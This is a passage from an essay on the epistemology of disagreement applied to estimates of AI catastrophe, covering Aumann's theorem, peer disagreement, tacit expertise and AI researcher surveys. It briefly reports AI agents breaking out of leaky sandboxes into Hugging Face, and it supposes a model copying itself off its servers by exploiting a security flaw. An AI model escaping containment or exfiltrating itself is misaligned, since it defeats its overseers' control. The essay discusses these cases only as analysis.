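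A must distrust B's insight a good deal to discount it as much as she does. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be real or an empty feeling. If it is real, B would have it in one in seven of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in six in seven of the others. If it is empty, he would have it half the time whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Averaging the two possibilities gives a probability of 9/28 if a catastrophe is coming and 19/28 if not, a ratio of 9/19, slightly less than 1/2. So even with this much distrust, A should come down from 40% to about 24%. To stay at 40%, she would have to be certain that the insight was worthless.

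They could also disagree about whether their evidence is independent. Perhaps A and B attended the same closed demonstration of a model, which has a likelihood ratio of 2 for anyone who saw it. A's remaining evidence has a ratio of 3, for a total of 6, and B's has a ratio of 1/12, for a total of 1/6. If they multiply their totals, they count the demonstration twice and stay at the starting odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Counting it once gives 2 × 3 × 1/12, or 1/2, which lowers the probability to about 5%. People with secret or tacit evidence will find this hard to get right, because they cannot easily check what evidence they share.

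This arithmetic also depends on A's knowing where B began. If B had been at 2% all along, his number would tell her about his starting point and nothing about any evidence. (The agreement theorems, which show that honest reasoners cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, need a common starting point too.)

### Discounting an opponent without assuming the answer

David Christensen, whose argument Whitaker discusses, would let A discount B's insight only if her reason for thinking B less reliable is independent of her reasoning about the matter in dispute. He gives the example of two friends whose wristwatches differ by ten minutes. The watches are of the same quality and have equally good records, so it would be silly to trust one because it is on your own wrist. A does much the same if she says that B's insight must be faulty because it points away from catastrophe.

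Looking at your own evidence again does not give you an independent reason. If Ana checks her charts and finds her answer more obvious than ever, she still has only the impression she began with, which was already part of her total evidence. Christensen would likewise have van Inwagen move towards Lewis's view, because van Inwagen could point to nothing outside their dispute that showed Lewis lacked an insight.

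Under the requirement, A may use her private evidence, but only once. Suppose a more confident researcher is at 90% and thinks there is an even chance that B's insight is worthless. After B reports it, she should think it 70% likely to be worthless, because he has told her something she considers probably false. She must still multiply her odds by 9/19, which takes her from 90% to 81%. Her lower opinion of B comes from weighing his report against her own evidence, so treating that opinion as a fresh reason to ignore him would count her evidence twice.

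Defenders of the steadfast view reply that sometimes you can see that the other person is wrong, and you need no independent reason to say so. Suppose five friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and you work out that each owes $43. If a friend who is equally good at arithmetic says $45, you should become less sure. If she says $450, which is more than the whole bill, you should keep your answer. Christensen agrees that you should keep it, but says you have an independent reason, because you have checked your answer against common sense and she probably has not.

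Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds this unconvincing. When you remember making the check, you are remembering your own reasoning, which Christensen told you to set aside. And even if you learned that your friend had made the same check, you should still reject $450. Bogardus also imagines that a neuroscientist has wired you to someone called Jones, so that you both have the same bodily sensations and are equally good at reporting them. You feel as if you have stepped in a bear trap, but Jones says that neither of you is in pain. You obviously should not start to doubt that you are in pain, whatever Jones's record. Adam Elga, another conciliationist, says you should give way if you think the two of you are equally likely to be right in such a disagreement, which Bogardus finds deeply implausible.

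Bogardus is a conciliationist, however, and his explanation keeps the exception narrow. In the extreme cases you "just see" the truth, without relying on a report from one of your faculties. In the ordinary restaurant case you rely on memory and several steps of arithmetic, so you should treat your answer as one report and your friend's as another. A forecast about AI also relies on memory, and it takes many more steps. Some forecasters may feel that they just see a catastrophe coming, and others that they just see that the idea is silly. They contradict each other, so at least some of them are wrong about what they see.

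According to Biro and Lampert, Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence should still count after a peer has disagreed. If Ana read the charts correctly and Ben misread them, the charts still support her answer, and it would be odd if only their two answers mattered now. The objection seems right about what the evidence supports, but Ana can't use it to work out whether she is the one who read the charts correctly, and Ben can appeal to it as easily as she can.

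Whitaker objects that looking for independent reasons can take too much effort. Two people who disagree about abortion could interview doctors, judges and ethicists, but he would not call them irrational for declining. The effort involved may excuse people from doing the research, but it does not explain why they should stay as confident as they were. Someone who advises a government on AI also has less excuse than most for not doing the research.

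In the AI dispute, the more serious difficulty is probably that people's views about the risk affect what they think makes someone a good judge of it. Someone who thinks the arguments for catastrophe are good will see ten years spent on them as training, while someone who thinks they are bad will see indoctrination. If A has to set aside her view of the arguments, she can't tell which it was, and she may have little left by which to judge her opponent. In that case, she also has no grounds for heavily discounting her opponent's judgment.

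### When the evidence is unequal

One might try to resist the case for giving way by arguing that the two camps are not peers. Nathan King's *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* (2012) agrees with Feldman and Warfield that real people are rarely peers in the strict sense, and adds that they seldom have good reason to think they are. Biro and Lampert go further, saying that strict peers could not disagree at all, since they would have the same evidence and would have applied the same abilities to it equally well.

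Neither argument helps the person who wants to hold firm. If two people disagree, Biro and Lampert's reasoning shows that one of them has better evidence or is judging it better, but not which one. King warns that the rarity of peers does not make disagreement harmless. When your opponent has different evidence, it is usually unclear whose is better, and that uncertainty is itself a problem. He suggests that sceptics about disputed beliefs could use the principle that your belief is not rational if you know somebody believes the opposite and you have no reason to think that your evidence and abilities make you more likely to be right.

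*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* (2021) restates King's principle so that it requires you to lower your confidence but not always to give up the belief. It then defends the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who rejects this requirement for much the same reason as Lougheed, that research may benefit when people keep working on disputed ideas. She is concerned with acceptance, which means being willing to use a claim as a premise in your work. The paper cites an experiment in which groups with a real dissenter did better than groups in which somebody played devil's advocate. But a researcher can accept in this sense that AI will go badly while giving that outcome a 10% chance, so the argument does not determine which probability A should report.

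A needs a reason to think she is better placed, and there are three likely places to find one. The first is a track record on the kind of question in dispute, like Ana's 25 out of 30, since an expert can be unreliable on one narrow topic. *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2020) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize winner and brilliant molecular biologist who was badly wrong about the benefits of huge doses of vitamin C. On that topic, a philosopher who had read some of the studies was a better guide than Pauling. So a record of building AI systems, or of spotting flaws in philosophical arguments, might be weak evidence of how well someone forecasts AI's effects on the world.

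One side may also have evidence that the other admits he lacks. King describes two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who share all their evidence except for one crucial clue that only Holmes has. Holmes is entitled to hold firm because he knows what the clue is and that Mason lacks it. A detective who knew only that the two files differed would have no such right. In the AI case, someone who has used an unreleased model can fairly claim to know more than an outsider about what that model can do. The outsider can grant this and still dispute the rest of the forecast.

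The remaining possibility is that B has no private evidence to match A's. Many people who dismiss the danger claim no special insight. They started with a low probability and have seen nothing to raise it. When A hears from one of them, she has no hidden likelihood ratio of 1/6 to take into account, though she may still have to defend her own starting point. But she should be careful about whom she puts in this group. In Feldman's quad example, the person who sees nobody has good eyesight and has looked, so his seeing nobody is evidence. Likewise, if B has trained as many models as A without coming to share her sense of danger, that is some evidence against it.

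### The position of someone with neither insight

Unlike A and B, most people who have to form a view about AI have no private evidence of their own. Suppose one of them, C, also starts at 10% and hears that A is now at 40% and B at 2%. Like Ben, she has only their word to go on, so she can't multiply her odds by 6. If she thinks that announcements like A's deserve a ratio of 3 and those like B's deserve 1/3, she stays at 10%. If she trusts A a little more than B and gives B's announcement only 1/2, she goes to about 14%.

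It may therefore be reasonable for A to stay at 25% and unreasonable for C to copy her. A knows what her evidence is and can judge its strength, as Ana could with the barometer reading, so C's ignorance of it gives A no reason to come down to 14%. But even if A is entitled to her estimate, that doesn't give C a reason to adopt it.

This difference is largest when the private evidence is a definite fact, such as a secret test result, and smaller when it is a feeling. If A introspects and finds only a strong conviction that AI will end badly, she has to judge it much as C does, by asking how often such convictions turn out to be right. She was then entitled to a ratio of 6 only if she had grounds for thinking her convictions that reliable, and she could share those grounds with C.

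C has no insight of her own to set aside, so she can more easily meet Christensen's requirement when she compares A with B. But she has trouble finding anything to compare. Biro and Lampert point out that when we rely on an expert, we have independent grounds for thinking he is one. C may have excellent grounds for thinking that A and B are experts on machine learning, but much weaker grounds for thinking that either is an expert on catastrophes that have never happened.

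Biro and Lampert describe a case from Comesaña and Tal in which all the researchers studying a question announce that they have found excellent evidence for a claim, then die before saying what it is. Biro and Lampert reply that the researchers might have misread their instruments, but allow that the rest of us could have an excellent reason to believe the claim. Suppose instead that half the researchers had announced excellent evidence for the claim and the other half excellent evidence against it. We could still ask which half had been right more often before, which had seen something the other had not, and whether everyone in one half had been reading the same instrument. C can ask the same questions about the two camps in the AI dispute, and she can also put them to the camps' members, who are still alive.

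## The mathematical case that private information cannot sustain disagreement

A and B came back to 10% only because each gave the other's evidence full credit, and either could have refused to. A well-known theorem seems to rule out that refusal. It applies even when neither person can say what their evidence is, so it is probably the most serious challenge to anyone who defends a disagreement with private reasons.

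### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. A person's prior is the probability they give the event before learning anything about the case at hand, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann also assumed that both people are Bayesians, who rule out whatever their evidence excludes and keep the relative odds of what remains.

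Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either 3 or 4. Ana learns only whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or exactly 9. Each knows which ranges the other can tell apart. The number is 1. Ana can tell that it is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. Ben can tell that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives it 1/2.

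Each can already work out the other's opinion. Ana knows that Ben must have learned "1–4", which makes his probability 1/2. Ben knows that Ana must have learned "1–3" or "4–6", and either would make hers 1/3. They can still disagree because their opinions are not common knowledge. Ben does not know that Ana knows his opinion. As far as he can tell, the number may be 4, in which case Ana would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6. She would then have to allow that Ben had learned "5–8" and thought a 3 or a 4 impossible.

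Talking closes the gap. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when two people with a common prior take turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other. Ana and Ben's conversation would go like this:

1. Ana says 1/3. She would have said 0 if the number had been 7, 8 or 9, so both can now rule those out.
2. Ben says 1/2. He would have said 0 if the number had been 5 or 6, so those go too.
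3. Ana says 1/3 again. If the number had been 4, she would by now have known it and said 1, so 4 goes as well.
4. Ben has only 1, 2 and 3 left, and says 1/3.

They now agree, though neither has told the other their evidence. Ana never changed her number, but Ben learned something from hearing her repeat it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such a conversation must end in agreement whenever the two people's evidence distinguishes only finitely many possibilities.

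The proof of Aumann's theorem relies on a fact about averages. If Ana's and Ben's posteriors are common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in some set of possibilities within which Ana would give the same probability whatever she had seen. Suppose that probability is 1/3. Her evidence divides the set into groups, and she gives 1/3 in each. The average across the groups is therefore also 1/3, which is what someone with her prior would say if they knew only that the truth was in the set. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and because he has the same prior and the set is the same, his probability must also be 1/3. At the end of the conversation, the set is {1, 2, 3}. At the start it was all nine numbers, across which Ana's probability would have varied.

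### How long it takes to agree

The theorem does not specify how long people would have to talk before agreeing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In a later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they prove that almost any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. For example, both might say 1/4 for several rounds and then jump together to 3/4. The only exception is that when one person claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once.

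Someone who reads the transcript of a long dispute about AI therefore cannot prove from the numbers alone that either side is irrational. But this is a weak defence of the people arguing, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis invent a set of possibilities for each transcript and choose the probabilities to reproduce its announcements. They do not claim that real stalemates arise this way.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that two people with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of agreeing within ε. Each message can be as short as two bits. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is some multiple of 1,000 messages. The number does not depend on how much either person knows, so someone with forty years of experience in machine learning would need no more messages than a beginner. The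 result contradicted Aaronson's initial conjecture that honest people might fail to agree because the conversation would take too long.

This is roughly because, as long as the two have at least a δ chance of being more than ε apart, whoever listens next can expect to forecast more accurately. The listener's expected squared error falls by at least about δε² each time. Squared error must stay between 0 and 1, so this can happen only about 1/(δε²) times.

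Processing the messages is much harder than sending them. Aaronson gives a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ at 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion. He admits this is not practical.

Later work greatly reduces what the theorem requires of the people talking. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a machine learning model making predictions about a long series of patients. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, they take turns announcing predictions until they agree within ε, and then they learn the outcome.

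Neither the doctor nor the model needs a prior, but each one's predictions must be calibrated given what the other has just said. For example, among all the cases in which the model said 30% just after the doctor said 50%, the outcome should occur 30% of the time, and the same should hold for every other pair of numbers in each round. If both meet this condition over a long enough series of patients, then for all but a fraction δ of them, the two agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions are also more accurate than the first predictions of either. A program can meet the condition using known, efficient algorithms.

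This result is encouraging for tacit expertise, because the doctor's sense of touch improves the joint forecast without her ever describing it. But learning how her forecasts and the model's should inform each other depends on having many patients whose outcomes are known, and people who disagree about AI catastrophe have no comparable series of cases.

### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Two perfect Bayesians may agree on a probability even when their combined evidence supports a very different one. Suppose that Ana and Ben each privately toss a fair coin, and someone asks whether the coins match. Each answers 1/2 whatever their own coin shows, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, however often they exchange probabilities. If they told each other how their coins landed, they would know whether the coins match.

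In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, and in a mathematical sense they are. If Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ana will say 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails. Ben can then work out which side she saw and whether the coins match. This works only if Ana reports her probability exactly and Ben knows why it might be 49%. An estimate that the risk from AI is "10 to 20%" is much less precise.

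A review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever* and posted on LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk), shows that people may need to talk even if they already agree. In its example, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and the side it favours comes up 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, but neither knows whether they saw the same one. If both saw heads, both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Benjamin hears Abigail's 90%, he raises his own estimate to about 94%, because she may have seen a different toss. If they told each other which toss they saw, they would end up at 99% if the tosses were different and stay at 90% if they were the same. Two worried employees of an AI laboratory are in much the same position if neither knows whether the other's worry comes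 from the same test.

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a result he reached with Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner. Agreement does imply accuracy when the two people's evidence has diminishing returns, so that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two thermometers in the same room are an example. If people with such evidence nearly agree, their estimates are close to what they would get by pooling everything they know. The coins are the opposite case, since each is worthless without the other.

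Evidence about AI could be of either sort. Suppose one employee knows that a new model will copy itself to another computer if it can, and another knows that a flaw in the security system will let it. Each may see little cause for alarm, and if they exchange only their probabilities, they may agree that the risk is low. So it can be worth asking two insiders for their reasons even when they agree.

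### From disagreement to dishonesty

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used these results to argue that most human disagreement is not honest. Their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?* describes someone's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted on the economics website Econlib, 2015). On this view, van Inwagen did not need Lewis to communicate any hidden insight, because he could learn from Lewis's opinion that there was something to take into account. Cowen and Hanson think that disagreements persist largely because people hold a prior belief that they reason better than others. Because people disapprove of this attitude in others, Cowen and Hanson conclude that those who rely on it are being dishonest, perhaps without realising it.

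A result that Aaronson credits to Hanson shows how far real arguments are from the Bayesian ideal. In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it may be a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. If she expected him to stay lower, she would have reason to think that his evidence supported a lower figure, and she should already have lowered her own estimate. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tells a sceptic that she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% should expect him to reply, on average, with 30%, but hardly anyone who has argued about AI expects that.

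Zack Davis's *Disagreement Comes from the Dark World*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026, reaches a conclusion close to Cowen and Hanson's. If you tell me the timetable has the bus coming in six minutes, I believe you at once, and we hardly notice that we disagreed. If my timetable says twenty minutes, we both conclude that one timetable is out of date and allow for either time. But disagreements that matter to people tend to last, and outsiders can predict who will say what. Davis infers that at least one party is behaving as if they had an aim other than finding the truth. He calls this dishonesty in a functional sense, which includes mere bias.

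Davis also warns against settling disagreements by compromise. Suppose Jade and Ruby look at a series of grey objects. Jade wrongly sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% as red. If each learns to see things the other's way, they will agree that 20% are green and 20% are red, which is further from the truth than either was at the start. Two biased camps on AI could likewise end up further from the truth if each conceded the points the other cared about most.

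Some readers of the essay replied that people may disagree honestly because they have not yet shared all their evidence, because sharing it would take too long, or because it is secret. In theory, none of these reasons justifies disagreement, since Ana and Ben agreed about the numbered draw without sharing what they had learned. The replies apply much better to real people, who cannot do the calculations needed to reach agreement without sharing their evidence.

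In *What is Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that rational beliefs are contagious among honest people who believe each other to be honest. He counts something as evidence about your shoelaces only if it would have been different had the laces been different. Light reflected from an untied lace passes this test, and so does the belief the light produces in you, if your eyes and brain are working properly. When you tell a friend on the phone that your laces are untied, your belief can therefore be evidence for her too. Yudkowsky therefore finds it suspicious to claim to believe something for private reasons that you cannot pass on. In his view, if you think other people should not adopt your belief, you are in effect admitting that it has no connection with the facts, and you should give it up.

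The argument is a good reply to Conee's professor, who taught that an intuition supports a belief only for the person who has it. But it requires only that the belief should spread to other people, even if the reasons for it can't be shared. The friend on the phone should believe what you say about your shoes without having seen them. A chicken sexer's opinion about a chick should convince anyone who knows his record, though he can't explain how he formed it. So a researcher may have private grounds for her 30% and still satisfy Yudkowsky, as long as she accepts that her opinion should move people who know how reliable she is, and that a reliable sceptic's opinion should move her. She would fail his test if she said that her insight justified her own belief but should count for nothing with anyone else.

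### Where the assumptions fail in the AI dispute

A concerned researcher may start from the idea that more capable species tend to displace less capable ones, while a sceptic may start from the idea that people usually learn to control their inventions. If these are different priors, Aumann's theorem does not apply to the disagreement between them.

Aaronson reports that Cowen and Hanson answer by asking what made the priors differ. If it was a teacher or a group of friends, the two people had the same prior before that influence, and whatever they learned from it is more evidence. If the difference is traced back far enough, it might have to be in their genes. But it is hard to be very confident in an opinion if you know you would have held the opposite one with different genes. Hanson has also argued that anyone who keeps an unusual prior must think that their own prior would have been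 different only if the relevant facts had been different, and that other people's priors have no such connection with the facts.

It is hard to answer Hanson's challenge just by appealing to a different prior, even if it seems a stretch to say that a newborn has a prior about AI. Different priors would explain why the camps disagree, but they justify holding firm only if someone has a reason to think their own prior is the better guide. The same applies to disputes about reliability. With a common prior, A and B would also have agreed on how far to trust each other's insights, so the disagreement that remained when each discounted the other's evidence also needs a justification.

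*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how AI systems and people could come to agree about the tasks they share. Nayebi proves that two parties can agree within ε with high probability even without a common prior, but the conversation may be far longer than Aaronson's. His bound on the number of messages is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. Each yes-or-no fact that bears on the question can double D, so thirty independent facts would give more than a billion states. Nayebi also assumes, as Aumann did, that each party knows what the other would learn in every state. Two people who start far apart on AI cannot fairly be called dishonest for failing to finish a conversation that long, but each should still take some account of what the other has said so far.

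Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that a common prior is not enough either. It identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each updates it in the Bayesian way, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that neither person takes in falsehoods as evidence. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions can allow people to disagree even when their opinions are common knowledge.

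One of his examples works like the roll of a die. Two people, Evens and Odds, want to know whether the number is even. Evens learns only whether it is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so she always puts the probability at 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). When it is low, he has the ordinary prior, on which all six numbers are equally likely, and he says 1/3. When it is high, he has a different prior, on which 5 is four times as likely as any other number, and he again says 1/3, so Evens learns nothing from his answer. If he had the ordinary prior in both cases, he would say 2/3 for a high number, and Evens could tell whether the number was low or high.

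Suppose the number is 1. Evens and Odds both have the ordinary prior, and both know this. But Odds thinks the number may be 3, and if it were, Evens would think it might be 4 and that Odds might have the strange prior. So it is not common knowledge between them that they share a prior, and they can go on saying 1/2 and 1/3 forever without either having made a mistake.

Holding firm is entirely reasonable here, and something similar may happen in the AI dispute. LeCun suspects that people in AI safety have an agenda, and they may well suspect that people who build AI are too attached to their work to see its dangers. Even if both sides started with the same beliefs, such suspicions could keep each from learning much from the other's probability estimate. Evens and Odds could end their disagreement by saying what they saw. People with evidence they cannot share can't do this, but they can at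 least tell each other what they believed at the start and what would have changed their minds.

People in the AI dispute also know each other's opinions less well than it seems, because public estimates of p(doom) often refer to different outcomes and time periods. A short conversation should clear up this confusion, so it isn't a lasting reason for anyone to keep their view when others disagree.

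The theorem is about what people actually believe, so announcements help only if they are sincere. Coxon's testimony about executives' private fears is a reason to give their public reassurances little weight, and someone who is unmoved by them may be reasonable. Good evidence that an opponent is biased can also justify discounting what he says, but your own bias cannot justify keeping your view, though it may explain why you have.

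Misplaced distrust can sustain disagreement, just as dishonesty can. One reader of Davis's essay pointed out that if I wrongly believe you lie about bus times, we will go on disagreeing even though we are both honest. By Christensen's requirement, I may still be reasonable if three people I know to be careful have mistakenly told me that you lie, but not if my only reason for distrusting you is that we disagree about the bus.

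Even people who trust each other completely may not know what to infer from each other's probabilities. The LessWrong reviewer imagines hearing that someone's probability is now 70% and having no idea what follows from it. Ben could rule out 4 when Ana repeated her 1/3 because he knew exactly what she might have learned, but nobody could list everything Hinton might have learned. This explains why exchanging probabilities so rarely settles anything, but it is no reason to ignore Hinton's number, since even a rough likelihood ratio would be better than none. The reviewer advises sharing observations and analysis instead. People who cannot do that could try to learn how to interpret each other's probabilities from forecasts about events they will both live to see, as in the case of the doctor and the model.

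## What hands-on machine learning experience can and cannot show

Many sceptics about AI catastrophe think their opinion should count for more because they have built AI systems and know from experience how they go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) presented the attack as partly what people worried about AI had long predicted. LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes (sealed-off computers meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed.

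LeCun has worked in the field for more than forty years. According to TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, a Polish report on his interview with Axios, he sees no qualitative difference between AI and earlier technological revolutions and thinks current systems are still not very good at reasoning. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports two of his reasons, that the urge to dominate is a biological trait and that engineers can build guardrails into machines.

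Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is sceptical of the more specific scenario in which an AI system makes a virus that kills everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. This objection seems to draw more on his doctorate in microbiology than on his experience with machine learning.

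### The same experience, opposite conclusions

Hinton and Bengio have built neural networks for about as long as LeCun, and both are worried. Hinton had long assumed that making networks more like brains would improve them. When he left Google in 2023, he said he now thought digital networks might be the better design, because many copies of one model can learn from different data and share everything they learn, which brains cannot do. That summer, Bengio told the US Senate that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

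Suppose a career in neural networks gave a person a 99% chance of sensing correctly whether a catastrophe was coming. Three such people, judging independently, would disagree only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 60%, they would disagree 72% of the time. The split among the three laureates is therefore about 24 times as likely if their experience is a poor guide to this question as if it is an excellent one. This ratio overstates the evidence, since people talk about these three partly because they disagree, but the rest of the field is divided too.

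In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports on the last survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

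The median researcher gives a probability at least a thousand times the 0.01% on record for LeCun, so anyone who says we should trust the people who work on AI has trouble defending his figure. But only about 10% of the people invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences. It also mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk, though someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still be more worried about something else.

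Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to answer the surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that, in the 2023 data, researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the number harder to treat as the product of expertise, because people who have thought little about a subject have probably not applied much professional skill to it.

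Experience of building neural networks is not a reason to trust LeCun over Hinton, or Hinton over LeCun, because both have it. It might still give practitioners as a group an advantage over outsiders, but this depends on what they have learned from it.

### What practitioners know but cannot say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples include recognising a face, which most of us do easily without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics laboratories in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

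In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said, perhaps because it is secret or because they do not realise anyone needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes only from living among people who have it. A cyclist needs it to ride through a busy city, where other road users follow unwritten conventions.

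Machine learning practitioners probably have all three. A team may know an unpublished setting that stops a training run from collapsing. An engineer may glance at a plot of a model's errors and see that the run is about to fail. Researchers learn from their colleagues which results to believe and which problems are worth a year's work.

Only some of this is impossible to put into words. If a sceptic's confidence depends on relational knowledge, he can be asked to explain it, and he may be able to even if he doesn't expect to. Collective knowledge is different because people pick up a group's prejudices along with its skills. A student may learn to laugh at talk of extinction in a laboratory where everyone else does, or to fear extinction in an AI safety group, and either reaction could feel like part of knowing the trade.

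Collins's physicists could at least find out whether they had learned what they needed, because the laser either worked or it didn't.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often experts' intuitions mislead them, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the expert's environment is regular enough for some cues to reliably predict outcomes, and if the expert has had long practice there with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse. Stock pickers have much less to learn from, because if public information predicted how a share would do, the price would already reflect it.

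Kahneman and Klein add that feeling confident is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, and that a professional can have skill at some tasks in a job and none at others without noticing where the skill stops. LeCun seems to apply this second point to other people. In an interview reported by TVN24, he says that economists, rather than the heads of technology companies, should speak about AI's effect on jobs.

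People in the dispute over AI catastrophe rely on practitioners to judge at least three things: which training runs will work, how fast AI will improve, and how systems more capable than people will behave. A practitioner might be good at judging one of these and no better than anyone else at judging another.

### Picking the idea that works

Practitioners' intuitions should be best about training runs and experiments, because a small experiment can give a result within hours and the same mistakes come up repeatedly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had done better on standard tests. They gave 45 pairs from five topics to 25 researchers in natural language processing,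 the branch of AI that deals with language. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Most had published on the topic they judged.

The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what one would expect from tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher on each topic, and together these five were right 60% of the time. This is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the luckiest would on average get more than six right. The researchers did not share much of an intuition either. They agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for people tossing coins.

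With only 45 pairs, the study cannot rule out modest skill. A panel that was right 60% of the time would do this badly about once in twelve tries. The pairs were also unusually hard, and published papers probably leave out many ideas that an experienced researcher would reject at once. The study also did not test an engineer's feel for a run already under way. But these researchers could not show good judgment even about experiments in their own specialities, which should worry anyone who assumes that a good feel for machine learning work extends to its future effects.

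Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. Training raised its accuracy on their full set of 1,585 test pairs from about 52% to 77%, and it scored 64% on the 45 pairs that the researchers judged. So the outcomes follow learnable patterns, and the researchers may have lacked feedback. They had published about 19 papers each on average, and nobody sees the results of 6,000 such comparisons in ordinary work.

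Later models may not need special training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

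### Forecasting how fast AI will improve

Feedback about progress comes more slowly, over years. The AI Impacts surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. According to Portfolio, the date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 for the 2022 survey.) AI Impacts notes that the largest change came within fourteen months. ChatGPT was released during that period, and AI researchers were apparently as surprised as many other people.

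Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, for the same reason that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to equal hers. Three revisions in the same direction suggest, but do not prove, that researchers were slow to take in what they were seeing. The surveys also drew on different people, because AI Impacts began inviting authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two.

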